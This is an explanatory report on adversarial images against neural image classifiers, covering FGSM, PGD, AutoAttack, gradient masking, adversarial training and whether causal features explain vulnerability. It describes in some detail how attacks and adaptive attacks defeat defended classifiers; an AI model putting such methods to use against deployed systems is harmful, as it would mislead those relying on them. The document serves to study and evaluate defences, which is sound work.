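# Causal modelling and uncertainty estimation as defences against adversarial images

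## What is an adversarial image, and how is resistance to it measured?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "lorry". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier returns the wrong label, usually with changes too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in neural networks in 2014. A decade of work on defences has reduced it but not eliminated it.

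One explanation is that networks learn whatever correlates with the label in their training pictures, whereas a person would look for what makes the label correct. This has led some researchers to build causal structure into classifiers. Others accept that attacked pictures will sometimes fool a classifier, and try to make it flag uncertain predictions. Whether either remedy appears to work depends heavily on how resistance is measured, and the field has a poor record of measuring it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, counted more than 3,000 papers on the topic and found it often unclear which approaches work and which only appear to.

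A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes that an attacker adds to these numbers. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, usually measured as how far any one value may move. The customary budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value go up or down by as much as 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the customary budget is 4/255.

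Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the attack budget. Ordinary accuracy is the same share with no attack. Nobody can search every possible perturbation for a large network, so researchers report the share of pictures that survived the attacks they tried, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Most networks have only this upper limit, but very occasionally a mathematical proof also gives a lower one. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, 32.64% of pictures survive attack and 32.24% are proven robust, so its robust accuracy lies between the two. This guarantee comes with a low ordinary accuracy of 44.73%.

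### Why faint changes add up

The simplest account of the effect comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2015, and it needs only a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive. An attacker who wants to lower the score goes through the values one at a time, lowering each one that has a positive weight and raising each one that has a negative weight, always by the full ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way and nothing cancels. The total shift is

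ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, with each value contributing only about 0.0003. A picture that started with a score of 0.5 ends at −0.46. The usual logistic formula converts these scores into probabilities of "cat" of 62% and 39%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attacker's changes move it roughly 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072), and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. A network can therefore classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still misclassify it after a change that nobody can see.

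### Following the gradient

A deep network is not linear, but close to any given picture it often behaves enough like a linear function for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2015 paper, is that trick. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient of L with respect to the picture x tells the attacker, for each pixel value, which direction makes the loss rise. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

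x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

This requires one gradient computation, but the gradient is calculated at the original picture, and the best direction may have changed once every value has moved by ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. It starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every value by a small amount α, such as 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range, and sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The attack repeats this 10, 20 or 100 times, and a careful attacker also restarts it from several random points and keeps the worst result for the model. Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model,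 including its weights and gradients.

Stronger attacks generally find more failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, attacked a small defended network on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 50.86% under ten PGD steps and 49.46% under twenty. A stronger set of attacks reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 46.34%.

### When the attack fails and the defence is still weak

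All of this relies on a useful gradient. If a defender multiplies the network's final scores by a thousand, the labels stay the same but the probabilities jump to 0 or 1, and the loss on a correctly labelled picture and its gradient both round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails to find the adversarial images, even though they still exist. Researchers call this fault gradient masking, and defenders can introduce it by accident.

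One of the PRBench results looks very much like a case of this. A model trained with CVaR, a method that samples random perturbations and concentrates on the most damaging ones, classified 33.45% of pictures correctly under twenty steps of PGD. It classified 0.0% correctly under the same number of steps of an attack with a different loss function, after Carlini and Wagner. Testing with PGD alone would have made the defence look moderately successful.

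AutoAttack, the field's standard test of robustness, is a fixed set of four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two of them are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One of these raises the usual loss, and the other raises a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a thousand. A third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a missing gradient does not stop it. It tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that help the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives the settings as 100 iterations and five restarts.

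Croce and colleagues demonstrated this counting on 50 pictures, 46 of which a defended network labelled correctly. Under plain PGD, its robust accuracy was 58%. The first self-tuning PGD attack made the network mislabel 19 of the 46, and the second made it mislabel one of the remaining 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 52% (26 out of 50). Fifty pictures are far too few to rank anything, but the order of the numbers is typical.

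Because the set of attacks is fixed, a defender can build something that happens to confuse all four. Evaluators therefore also run adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. On RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that passes on only the largest signals in each layer, scores 18.50% under AutoAttack. One restart of self-tuning PGD and thirty restarts of Square Attack reduce that score to 7.40%. A different model with the same defence scored 0.16% under an adaptive attack.

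In a more recent case, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took networks that others had already defended and added an operator that flattens small deviations of the internal signals from their average. It reported a new CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% under AutoAttack, up from 73.71% for the same network without the operator. Because a flattened signal has no gradient, the adaptive attack uses the operator unchanged to compute the label but replaces it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. This attack eliminated the gain on three networks. The record score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the score without the operator. A second CIFAR-10 network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the operator. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, RobustBench reports a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without the operator.

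Some defences add random noise to the picture or redraw part of the network each time it runs. A Bayesian neural network, for example, draws its weights from a probability distribution. An attacker who computes a single gradient gets the gradient for one draw, but the classifier uses another draw when it labels the picture, so the attack often fails and the defence looks stronger than it is. The defence relies on the average prediction over many draws, which is a fixed function of the picture. The attacker must therefore compute the gradient of the loss of that averaged prediction before each step.

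For example, if a pixel's true average gradient is 0.1 and the noise on a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, one draw gives the attacker the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 400 draws reduces that standard deviation to 0.05 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time. The final scoring must also use the average, because otherwise an image can pass or fail by chance on a single draw.

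Croce and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping such defences off their ranking. They accept only classifiers that have, in general, non-zero gradients, that give the same output every time, and that run no optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules, except those with a provable guarantee, often make gradient attacks harder without much improving robustness. These rules are sensible, but they exclude Bayesian networks with randomly drawn weights from the standard ranking, so the published scores for these networks depend on how hard their own developers tried to break them.

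### Training on attacked images

The defence that has held up best is also the most literal one. In adversarial training, the defender attacks each training picture and teaches the network the correct label for the attacked version. With θ for the network's weights, f for the network and E for the average over the training data, the aim is to

minimise over θ: E( max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ).

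The inner "max" is the worst picture within the budget, which in practice means the worst that a few steps of PGD can find. The outer "min" is ordinary training. A common variant, TRADES, splits the task in two. It asks the network to label the unaltered picture correctly and adds a penalty for any disagreement between its predictions on the unaltered and the attacked picture:

minimise over θ: E( L(f(x; θ), y) + λ · max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ).

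Here p(x) is the list of label probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. λ sets how much ordinary accuracy the defender will trade for stability. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly on a small CIFAR-10 network. PGD training reached 83.83% ordinary and 46.34% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 83.34% and 48.99%. Most of the causal methods add a term to one of these two objectives, so they should be compared with a well-tuned version of the objective they started from.

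### The record in 2026

On RobustBench in April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 73.71% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget, and 93.68% of ordinary pictures. The model from the 2018 paper that established PGD training scores 44.04% under attack and 87.14% on ordinary pictures, while an undefended network scores 0.0% and 94.78%. Defences have improved, but the leading entry dates from 2024 and still fails under attack on about a fifth of the pictures it otherwise labels correctly. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is much lower, at about 43%.

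The best AutoAttack score on RobustBench's ImageNet ranking is 62.12%, from a network with the MeanSparse operator and 78.80% ordinary accuracy. Given what happened to that operator on the smaller pictures, the 59.56% that Amini and colleagues report for the network without it is the safer figure. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% for a defended Swin-L, a large transformer, but on a sample of 1,000 pictures, where sampling error alone is about a point and a half either way. Outside the ranking, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported about 71% under AutoAttack for ViT-g, a much larger transformer. The ranked networks therefore score around 60%, and sheer scale has taken at least one network about ten points higher. All these figures are for half the CIFAR-10 budget.

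The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is easy to underestimate. The CIFAR-10 leader seems to lose only about one point compared with the undefended network on the same ranking, but it is a much larger network and had 300 million extra synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On average, the defended models scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Of the 184 models with such a match, about half were matched to a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of the same one, though all the ImageNet matches were direct. The most robust ImageNet model trails the best undefended classifier, which scores 91.0%, by 12.2 points.

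Adversarial training also takes more compute, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* gives this as the reason the method is hard to scale up. In the PRBench measurements, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 with PGD training. Training on synthetic images adds further compute. The leading model used 6,000 of them for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

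Larger networks do better under attack, but they remain vulnerable. Of the four defended ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues examined, the smallest has 44.5 million parameters, and its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2% under AutoAttack. The two largest, with nearly 200 million each, fell from 79.7% to 62.3% and from 78.8% to 60.1%. An attacker can therefore still make the best of them misclassify more than a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Although large for this literature, these vision models are small compared with commercial systems that handle both text and images, which neither RobustBench nor PRBench covers.

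High robust accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network will handle other kinds of distortion or label images as people do. Croce and colleagues tested three defended CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog and got accuracies between 22.0% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. They note that adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many types of corruption. Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people. For each pair of their four classifiers, they used an image generator to produce pictures that the two confidently labelled differently, 1,008 pictures in all, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. On the pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%.

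When two classifiers disagree and a person must side with one of them, the average agreement has to be 50%, so that figure shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. The 17 other robust models provide a better test because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training alone evidently does not make a network rely on the same things people do.

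### Worst case and average case

Robust accuracy measures whether any perturbation within the budget fools the classifier. Probabilistic robustness is instead the probability that the classifier still gives a picture x its correct label y after random noise of a chosen type and size is added. PRBench is the first benchmark devoted to probabilistic robustness, and it covers 229 models on seven image datasets. The results below are for one small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, and noise of 0.03 is close to the usual budget of 8/255.

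| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Probabilistic robustness, noise 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| With random noise added | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 99.55 | 94.55 | 25 |
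| AT-PR (adversarial training aimed at probabilistic robustness) | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |

The top row shows the same pattern as the linear example. An undefended network withstands random noise at the usual budget 97.64% of the time, but an attacker with the same budget defeats it on every image. Training with random noise raises the 97.64% figure, but the attacker still succeeds on every image.

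Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free", and that there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately. Their measure favours this conclusion because it covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly before noise was added. It therefore leaves out the effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy, which it lowers by about ten points. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all pictures that a network labels correctly both before and after noise is added. With noise of 0.03, this share is 92.6% for the undefended network and 83.5% for the PGD-trained network. With noise of 0.12, the shares are 44.6% and 79.5%. The undefended network is therefore the better choice if the concern is slight sensor noise, but not if it is heavy noise.

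Neither figure is a good measure of resistance to a deliberate attacker, who does not pick perturbations at random. This report assesses causal classifiers and uncertainty estimates as defences against attackers, so the measure that matters is robust accuracy under a strong attack, adaptive where possible.

### A cow on grass

Causal defences have their own vocabulary, most of which can be explained with one example. Suppose half the photographs in a set were taken on farms and half on beaches. Of the farm photographs, 80% show a cow and 90% show grass. Of the beach photographs, 10% show a cow and 10% show grass. Within each place, whether a photograph shows a cow is independent of whether it shows grass.

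A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this example, arrows run from the place to the cow and the grass, from the cow to its outline in the picture, and from the outline and the grass to the pixels. No arrow connects the cow and the grass, but they are correlated because the place affects both. A cow appears in 73% of the photographs with grass and 17% of those without. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the data but is not causal. If nobody recorded the place, it is a confounder, an unobserved common cause that makes two variables correlate. If somebody had recorded it, they could compare farm with farm and beach with beach, and the correlation would disappear.

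Of the photographs that happen to contain grass, 73% also contain a cow. An intervention would put the grass there deliberately. Suppose someone lays turf at every site, including beaches, before the photographer arrives. Every photograph now contains grass, but only 45% contain a cow, the same share as in the whole original collection, because turf does not attract cows. In the usual notation, P(cow | grass) is 73% and P(cow | do(grass)) is 45%. A classifier that learned "grass means cow" from the original photographs would do badly on the new ones.

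The animal's outline is a causal feature because it results from the presence of the cow, which makes the label correct. Intervening on the animal distinguishes the outline from the grass. If a real cow were placed in front of every camera, its outline would appear in every photograph, but grass would still appear in only half of them, compared with 81% of the original cow photographs. Intervening on the outline would not distinguish them, because standing a cardboard cow in a field does not produce a real cow any more than adding grass does.

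An attacker's perturbation is an intervention, because it sets pixel values from outside, regardless of what the scene contained. This is partly why causal methods appealed to people working on defences. But a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 is too small to turn sand into grass, so if spurious correlations make classifiers vulnerable, they must include patterns far fainter than grass.

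## Are classifiers fooled because they learn correlations instead of causes?

The causal explanation of adversarial images is an argument in four steps:

1. A network fits any pattern in its training pictures that predicts the label.
2. Some of those patterns are not causal, like the grass around a cow.
3. Attackers alter the non-causal patterns and leave the causal ones alone.
4. People rely on causal features, such as an animal's outline, so the alterations do not affect them.

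If all of this is true, a classifier that used only causal features should resist attack about as well as people do. Networks clearly fit whatever predicts the label, and few researchers would deny that some of it is non-causal. The claim about what attackers alter is weaker. Whether a pattern is causal doesn't determine how easy it is to alter, but the literature often treats evidence about one property as evidence about the other.

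### Working backwards from picture to label

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, gave a version of the diagnosis that doesn't involve backgrounds. They treat the intention behind a label as the cause and the picture as the effect, since someone who intends to write a 7 moves their hand and leaves ink on the paper. A classifier has to work backwards from effect to cause, which they call anti-causal learning.

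Kilbertus and colleagues argue that predicting effects from causes is usually stable, but inferring causes from effects often isn't. A hand turns intentions into ink in the same way whichever digits people happen to write, so a good model of that process should also work in unfamiliar cases, but a model of the inverse isn't guaranteed to. In a toy process that shrinks its input a hundredfold, an error of 0.03 becomes 0.0003 when the process is run forwards and 3 when it is run backwards. On this view, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an effect that produces a large change in the inferred cause. They accept that working backwards often succeeds anyway, partly because a label is much less detailed than the brain state that led to it.

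They propose a classifier that searches for the cause of a picture by guessing one, running the forward model and comparing the result with the picture. In their example, a 3D graphics program renders objects from every angle until it reproduces a photograph of a cat. No rendering of a teapot will match the photograph. If the forward model is known exactly, gives one output for each cause and has a finite list of possible causes, trying them all will either find one that reproduces the picture or show that there is none. They conclude that such a classifier "cannot be fooled".

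This guarantee is weaker than it seems. An attacked picture may have no exact match, in which case the search returns no label, which robust accuracy counts as a failure. If the program accepts near matches instead, someone has to decide how close a match must be, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that all the possible causes of a picture belong to one class, which is not true of a sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that learning a reliable causal model and searching it efficiently are the main obstacles.

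In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) proposed the link between causality and adversarial images as a hypothesis. The theoretical guarantee that a trained network will work on new pictures assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training pictures. An attacked picture does not, so the guarantee does not apply. They compare this with predicting births from the number of storks, which works until someone brings in more storks. The argument is correct, but it does not explain what is special about the attacker's changes. Random noise also takes a picture outside the training distribution, yet the undefended network in PRBench almost always withstood faint noise.

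Schölkopf and colleagues also point out that the same set of labelled digits could have arisen in three ways. A writer might receive labels and write the matching digits, a writer might choose which digits to write and record their labels, or someone might label finished pictures. They hope for robustness in the third case, where the picture causes the label. A network that approximated the labeller's procedure should then be harder to attack, because a causal mechanism holds under every permitted intervention.

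Kilbertus and colleagues assumed the opposite causal direction. Either direction is defensible for CIFAR-10, since a frog caused the photograph and a person looking at the photograph caused the label. In a footnote, Schölkopf and colleagues concede that attacks may still exploit flaws in the network's approximation of the mechanism. Every trained network is an approximation, so such flaws could explain most successful attacks. Both papers rely on argument, and the experiments relevant to the diagnosis come from other work.

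### A handful of pictures is enough

The claim that networks fit any predictive pattern has good support. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class, trained a network, and added the same pattern to test pictures. For a ten-class collection, they counted a test picture as affected if the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. When the pattern was strong random noise, marking only one to three of at least 50,000 training pictures significantly increased the share of affected test pictures. Accuracy on unmarked pictures hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

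The networks generally learned patterns spread across the whole picture more easily than small marks in a corner. This suggests a possible link to adversarial perturbations, which are also spread out. But even the faintest of the random patterns could change a pixel value by up to 0.25, about eight times the usual limit for adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows how readily networks pick up correlations, but it doesn't show whether an attacker limited to faint changes exploits them.

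### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence that attackers do exploit predictive patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function that turns a picture into a number a feature, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature scaled to average zero, a feature f is useful if

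E( y · f(x) ) > 0,

so that its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E( min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ) > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its link with the label. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so it does not favour robust ones.

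To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training picture and altered the picture until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered picture with the wrong class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

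With targets chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with far fewer classes. Networks trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet.

A harder version gave each class a fixed target label so that, for example, every picture labelled "frog" showed a dog. A network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would mislabel real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. This is very hard to explain unless the faint perturbations contain something that also appears with frogs in normal photographs.

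The same idea would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar pictures would pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target collection. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

### The replies, and how much of the effect is real

In one of two replies in 2019, Gabriel Goh suggested that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features, and that the new networks learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this explains a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It poorly explains the fixed-target result, where the robust features visible in each picture point to the wrong class.

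Goh also noted that a feature could meet the definition of non-robust by mixing a robust signal, such as an outline, with fragile noise unrelated to the label. An attacker could flip such a feature by changing only the noise. But a network trained on the flipped noise would learn nothing about real frogs, so features of this kind cannot have produced the results.

Preetum Nakkiran's reply raised a stronger objection. He built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on the perturbed images do not learn to classify normal ones. Adversarial images can therefore exploit "bugs", or faults in one particular network, without relying on any predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues agree, and say their results establish one cause of vulnerability without ruling out others.

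*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on normal test pictures.

| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| Attacked, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Attacked, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 33.4 |
| Bugs only, random wrong labels | – | 11.3 |
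| Bugs only, fixed wrong labels | – | 7.8 |

The original finding held up, although the fixed-target figure was ten points lower. A classifier trained on bugs was about as accurate as guessing. The bugs were also less stable than ordinary attacked pictures. Slight rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct label to 85.7% of the bugs, while 95.1% of the ordinary attacked pictures kept the attacker's label.

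Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common bugs are in ordinary attacks. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how far a successful attack on the original also moved the copies' average prediction. If that prediction barely moves, the attack probably exploits a fault peculiar to one network. If it moves as far as it would for a normal picture of another class, the attack has probably altered a pattern in the data. They counted an attack as a bug when the prediction moved less than a tenth as far as it would for such a picture. By this measure, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on an undefended network at a budget of 1/255, but 0.2% at 8/255.

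The measure has a weakness, because copies of one design may share faults unrelated to the data. But a new network could not learn to recognise normal frogs from shared faults, so the training experiments make this explanation unlikely for most attacks. Crawford and colleagues also caution that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum.

For an undefended network at the usual budget, attackers therefore mostly exploit patterns that predict the label. But after adversarial training, which is the starting point for most causal defences, 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 counted as bugs. A better choice of features would not obviously remove them.

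Researchers also dispute whether cleaning the data can produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. They reported that ordinary training on these pictures gave good accuracy under attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, this method gave 42.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 83.2% and 61.6%.

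In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues interpreted a gap like this as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because most of the successful attacks at 8/255 again exploited fragile patterns. They argue that the network had rebuilt non-robust features from supposedly robust pictures, since a feature depends on both what a picture contains and how the network processes it. This counts against trying to make a classifier robust only by removing spurious features from its training data.

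### Two meanings of "spurious"

None of these experiments tested whether the fragile patterns are non-causal. The fine texture of a cow's coat, for example, is in a photograph because a cow was there, so it is a causal feature. An attacker may still be able to overwrite it with changes too faint to notice, which would make the texture non-robust but not spurious in the causal sense.

Yang and colleagues use "spurious" in that causal sense. Other writers shift from that sense to using the word for patterns that are easily reversed. In their 2022 paper *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi cited three works for the claim that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability. One was the paper on CausalAdv, a defence that starts from a causal graph. Another was by Ilyas and colleagues, who made no claim about which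 features are causal.

The two properties can occur in any combination, as these illustrations show.

| | Hard to reverse within 8/255 | Easy to reverse within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | The outline of the cow | The fine texture of its coat |
| **Non-causal** | Grass in the background | A faint sensor pattern from the camera used on farms |

In an invented example, a classifier has to tell apart two classes, +1 and −1, and can use two features.

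The causal feature averages +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The spurious feature is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. The attacker may move each feature by 8/255, or about 0.031.

A classifier that uses the sign of the causal feature is right about 98% of the time on ordinary data, because each class's average lies two standard deviations from zero. An attack moves the positive class's average from 0.02 to −0.011, more than one standard deviation below zero, and accuracy drops to about 13%. A classifier that uses the sign of the spurious feature is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 95% under attack because the attacker can move 0.5 only as far as 0.469, which doesn't change the sign.

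If the classifier combines the sign of the spurious feature with the value of the causal one, weighting each by the evidence it gives on ordinary data, its accuracy is about 99% on ordinary data and about 33% under attack. Both figures are higher than with the causal feature alone, so a defender who removed the spurious feature because it isn't causal would lower accuracy under attack back to 13%.

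The causal classifier is better when the background changes, because the feature it relies on still predicts the label. If the cows were photographed on beaches, the spurious feature would stop predicting the label, and the classifier that relied on it would fall from 95% to 50% accuracy, while the causal one would stay at 98%. If the sizes of the two features were swapped, the causal classifier would also do better under attack, and the causal diagnosis would then be right. Whether a feature withstands the attack depends on its size relative to the attack budget, not on whether it is causal.

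### Adversarial training and the background

Moayeri and colleagues give the example a more general form and test it on real networks. Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are merely correlated with the core ones. With normally distributed data, they show that training against an attacker amounts to minimising

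c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)².

Here σ is the typical size of the model's ordinary error, ε is the budget, and c₁ ≈ 0.80 and c₂ ≈ 0.36 are constants. The term ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the model's weights, and its formula depends on how the rules limit the attacker.

If the limit applies to the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the size of the weights is measured the same way. For two features that carry the same information, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a size of 1, while 0.5 on each gives about 0.71. Spreading weight over more features, including spurious ones, helps the model because the attacker has to spread the change too.

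If the limit applies to each value separately (the ℓ∞ norm, as with 8/255), the size is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight does not help in itself. Using a spurious feature with larger values than the core features does help, because a smaller weight then has the same effect. The two-feature example is an extreme case of this.

Moayeri and colleagues used two network designs, ResNet18 and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet. They took adversarially trained versions of each design with five budgets for each of the two kinds of limit, twenty models in all, and compared them with ordinary networks on five datasets.

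ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and includes versions with the backgrounds exchanged. One test set takes the new background from another picture of the same class, and another takes it from a random picture. The difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the background. This difference was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten models adversarially trained with a total limit, but for only five of the ten trained with a per-value limit. In the most striking case, an adversarially trained ResNet50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds stopped matching the class, against 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50.

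The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer of each network on these pictures, then compared its accuracy on birds against usual and unusual backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the matching ordinary network's in all ten models adversarially trained with a limit on the total change to the image, and in six of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each value.

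Two other datasets mark which parts of a picture belong to the object, so researchers can add noise to the object and to its surroundings separately and see which a network depends on more. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, both kinds of adversarial training lowered the networks' relative sensitivity to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand, only training with a total limit did. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds are a weaker signal on Salient ImageNet-1M because a smaller change can make a background suggest another class when there are a thousand classes than when there are ten very different ones.

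The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, has photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower scores on ordinary ImageNet would predict. They had no such extra loss on pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, which leaves the link between object and background intact. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not explain all of the extra loss.

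These results are convincing for attacks with a limit on total size, but much weaker for attacks with a per-value limit, the kind used for the 8/255 budget and most of the figures in this field. Chance alone would give five out of ten on average, and six out of ten is little better. The ten models also share two designs and one training collection, so they are not ten independent tests. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is smaller for these models, and their theory predicts it only when the spurious features are large enough.

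In a last experiment, they added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 by giving most training pictures in five of the ten classes a slight red tint and most in the other five a slight green one. The remaining pictures got the opposite tint. Then they attacked the trained networks on test pictures tinted in the same proportions. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more attacked pictures the networks classified correctly. Going from the least to the most reliable tint changed accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it changed accuracy without an attack.

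Moayeri and colleagues call this example contrived and note that their spurious features may differ from the ones that earlier work blamed. This reservation is fair because a background is large and hard to reverse, so attackers could still exploit faint non-causal patterns as well. But the results rule out the general claim that relying on spurious correlations makes a network easier to attack, so removing spurious features will not always help.

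### Geometry and too little data

Other explanations don't use causal language. In the linear example of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, for instance, thousands of small changes add up whether or not the pixels are causal.

Another argument rests on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose pictures were random points with 3,072 values, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical point would lie about 55 units from the centre. If a classifier got 1% of all points wrong, at least half of all points would lie within 2.33 units of a wrongly classified one, however the errors were arranged. For those points, a change of about 4% of the typical distance from the centre would be enough to cause a mistake. This would also apply to a classifier that used only causal features.

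Real pictures do not follow a bell curve, so the calculation is only suggestive. It also cannot explain why networks differ so much in their accuracy under attack. Adversarial training greatly improves that accuracy, even though defended and undefended networks take the same 3,072 input values. Geometry may limit what any defence can achieve, but undefended networks evidently fall far short of that limit.

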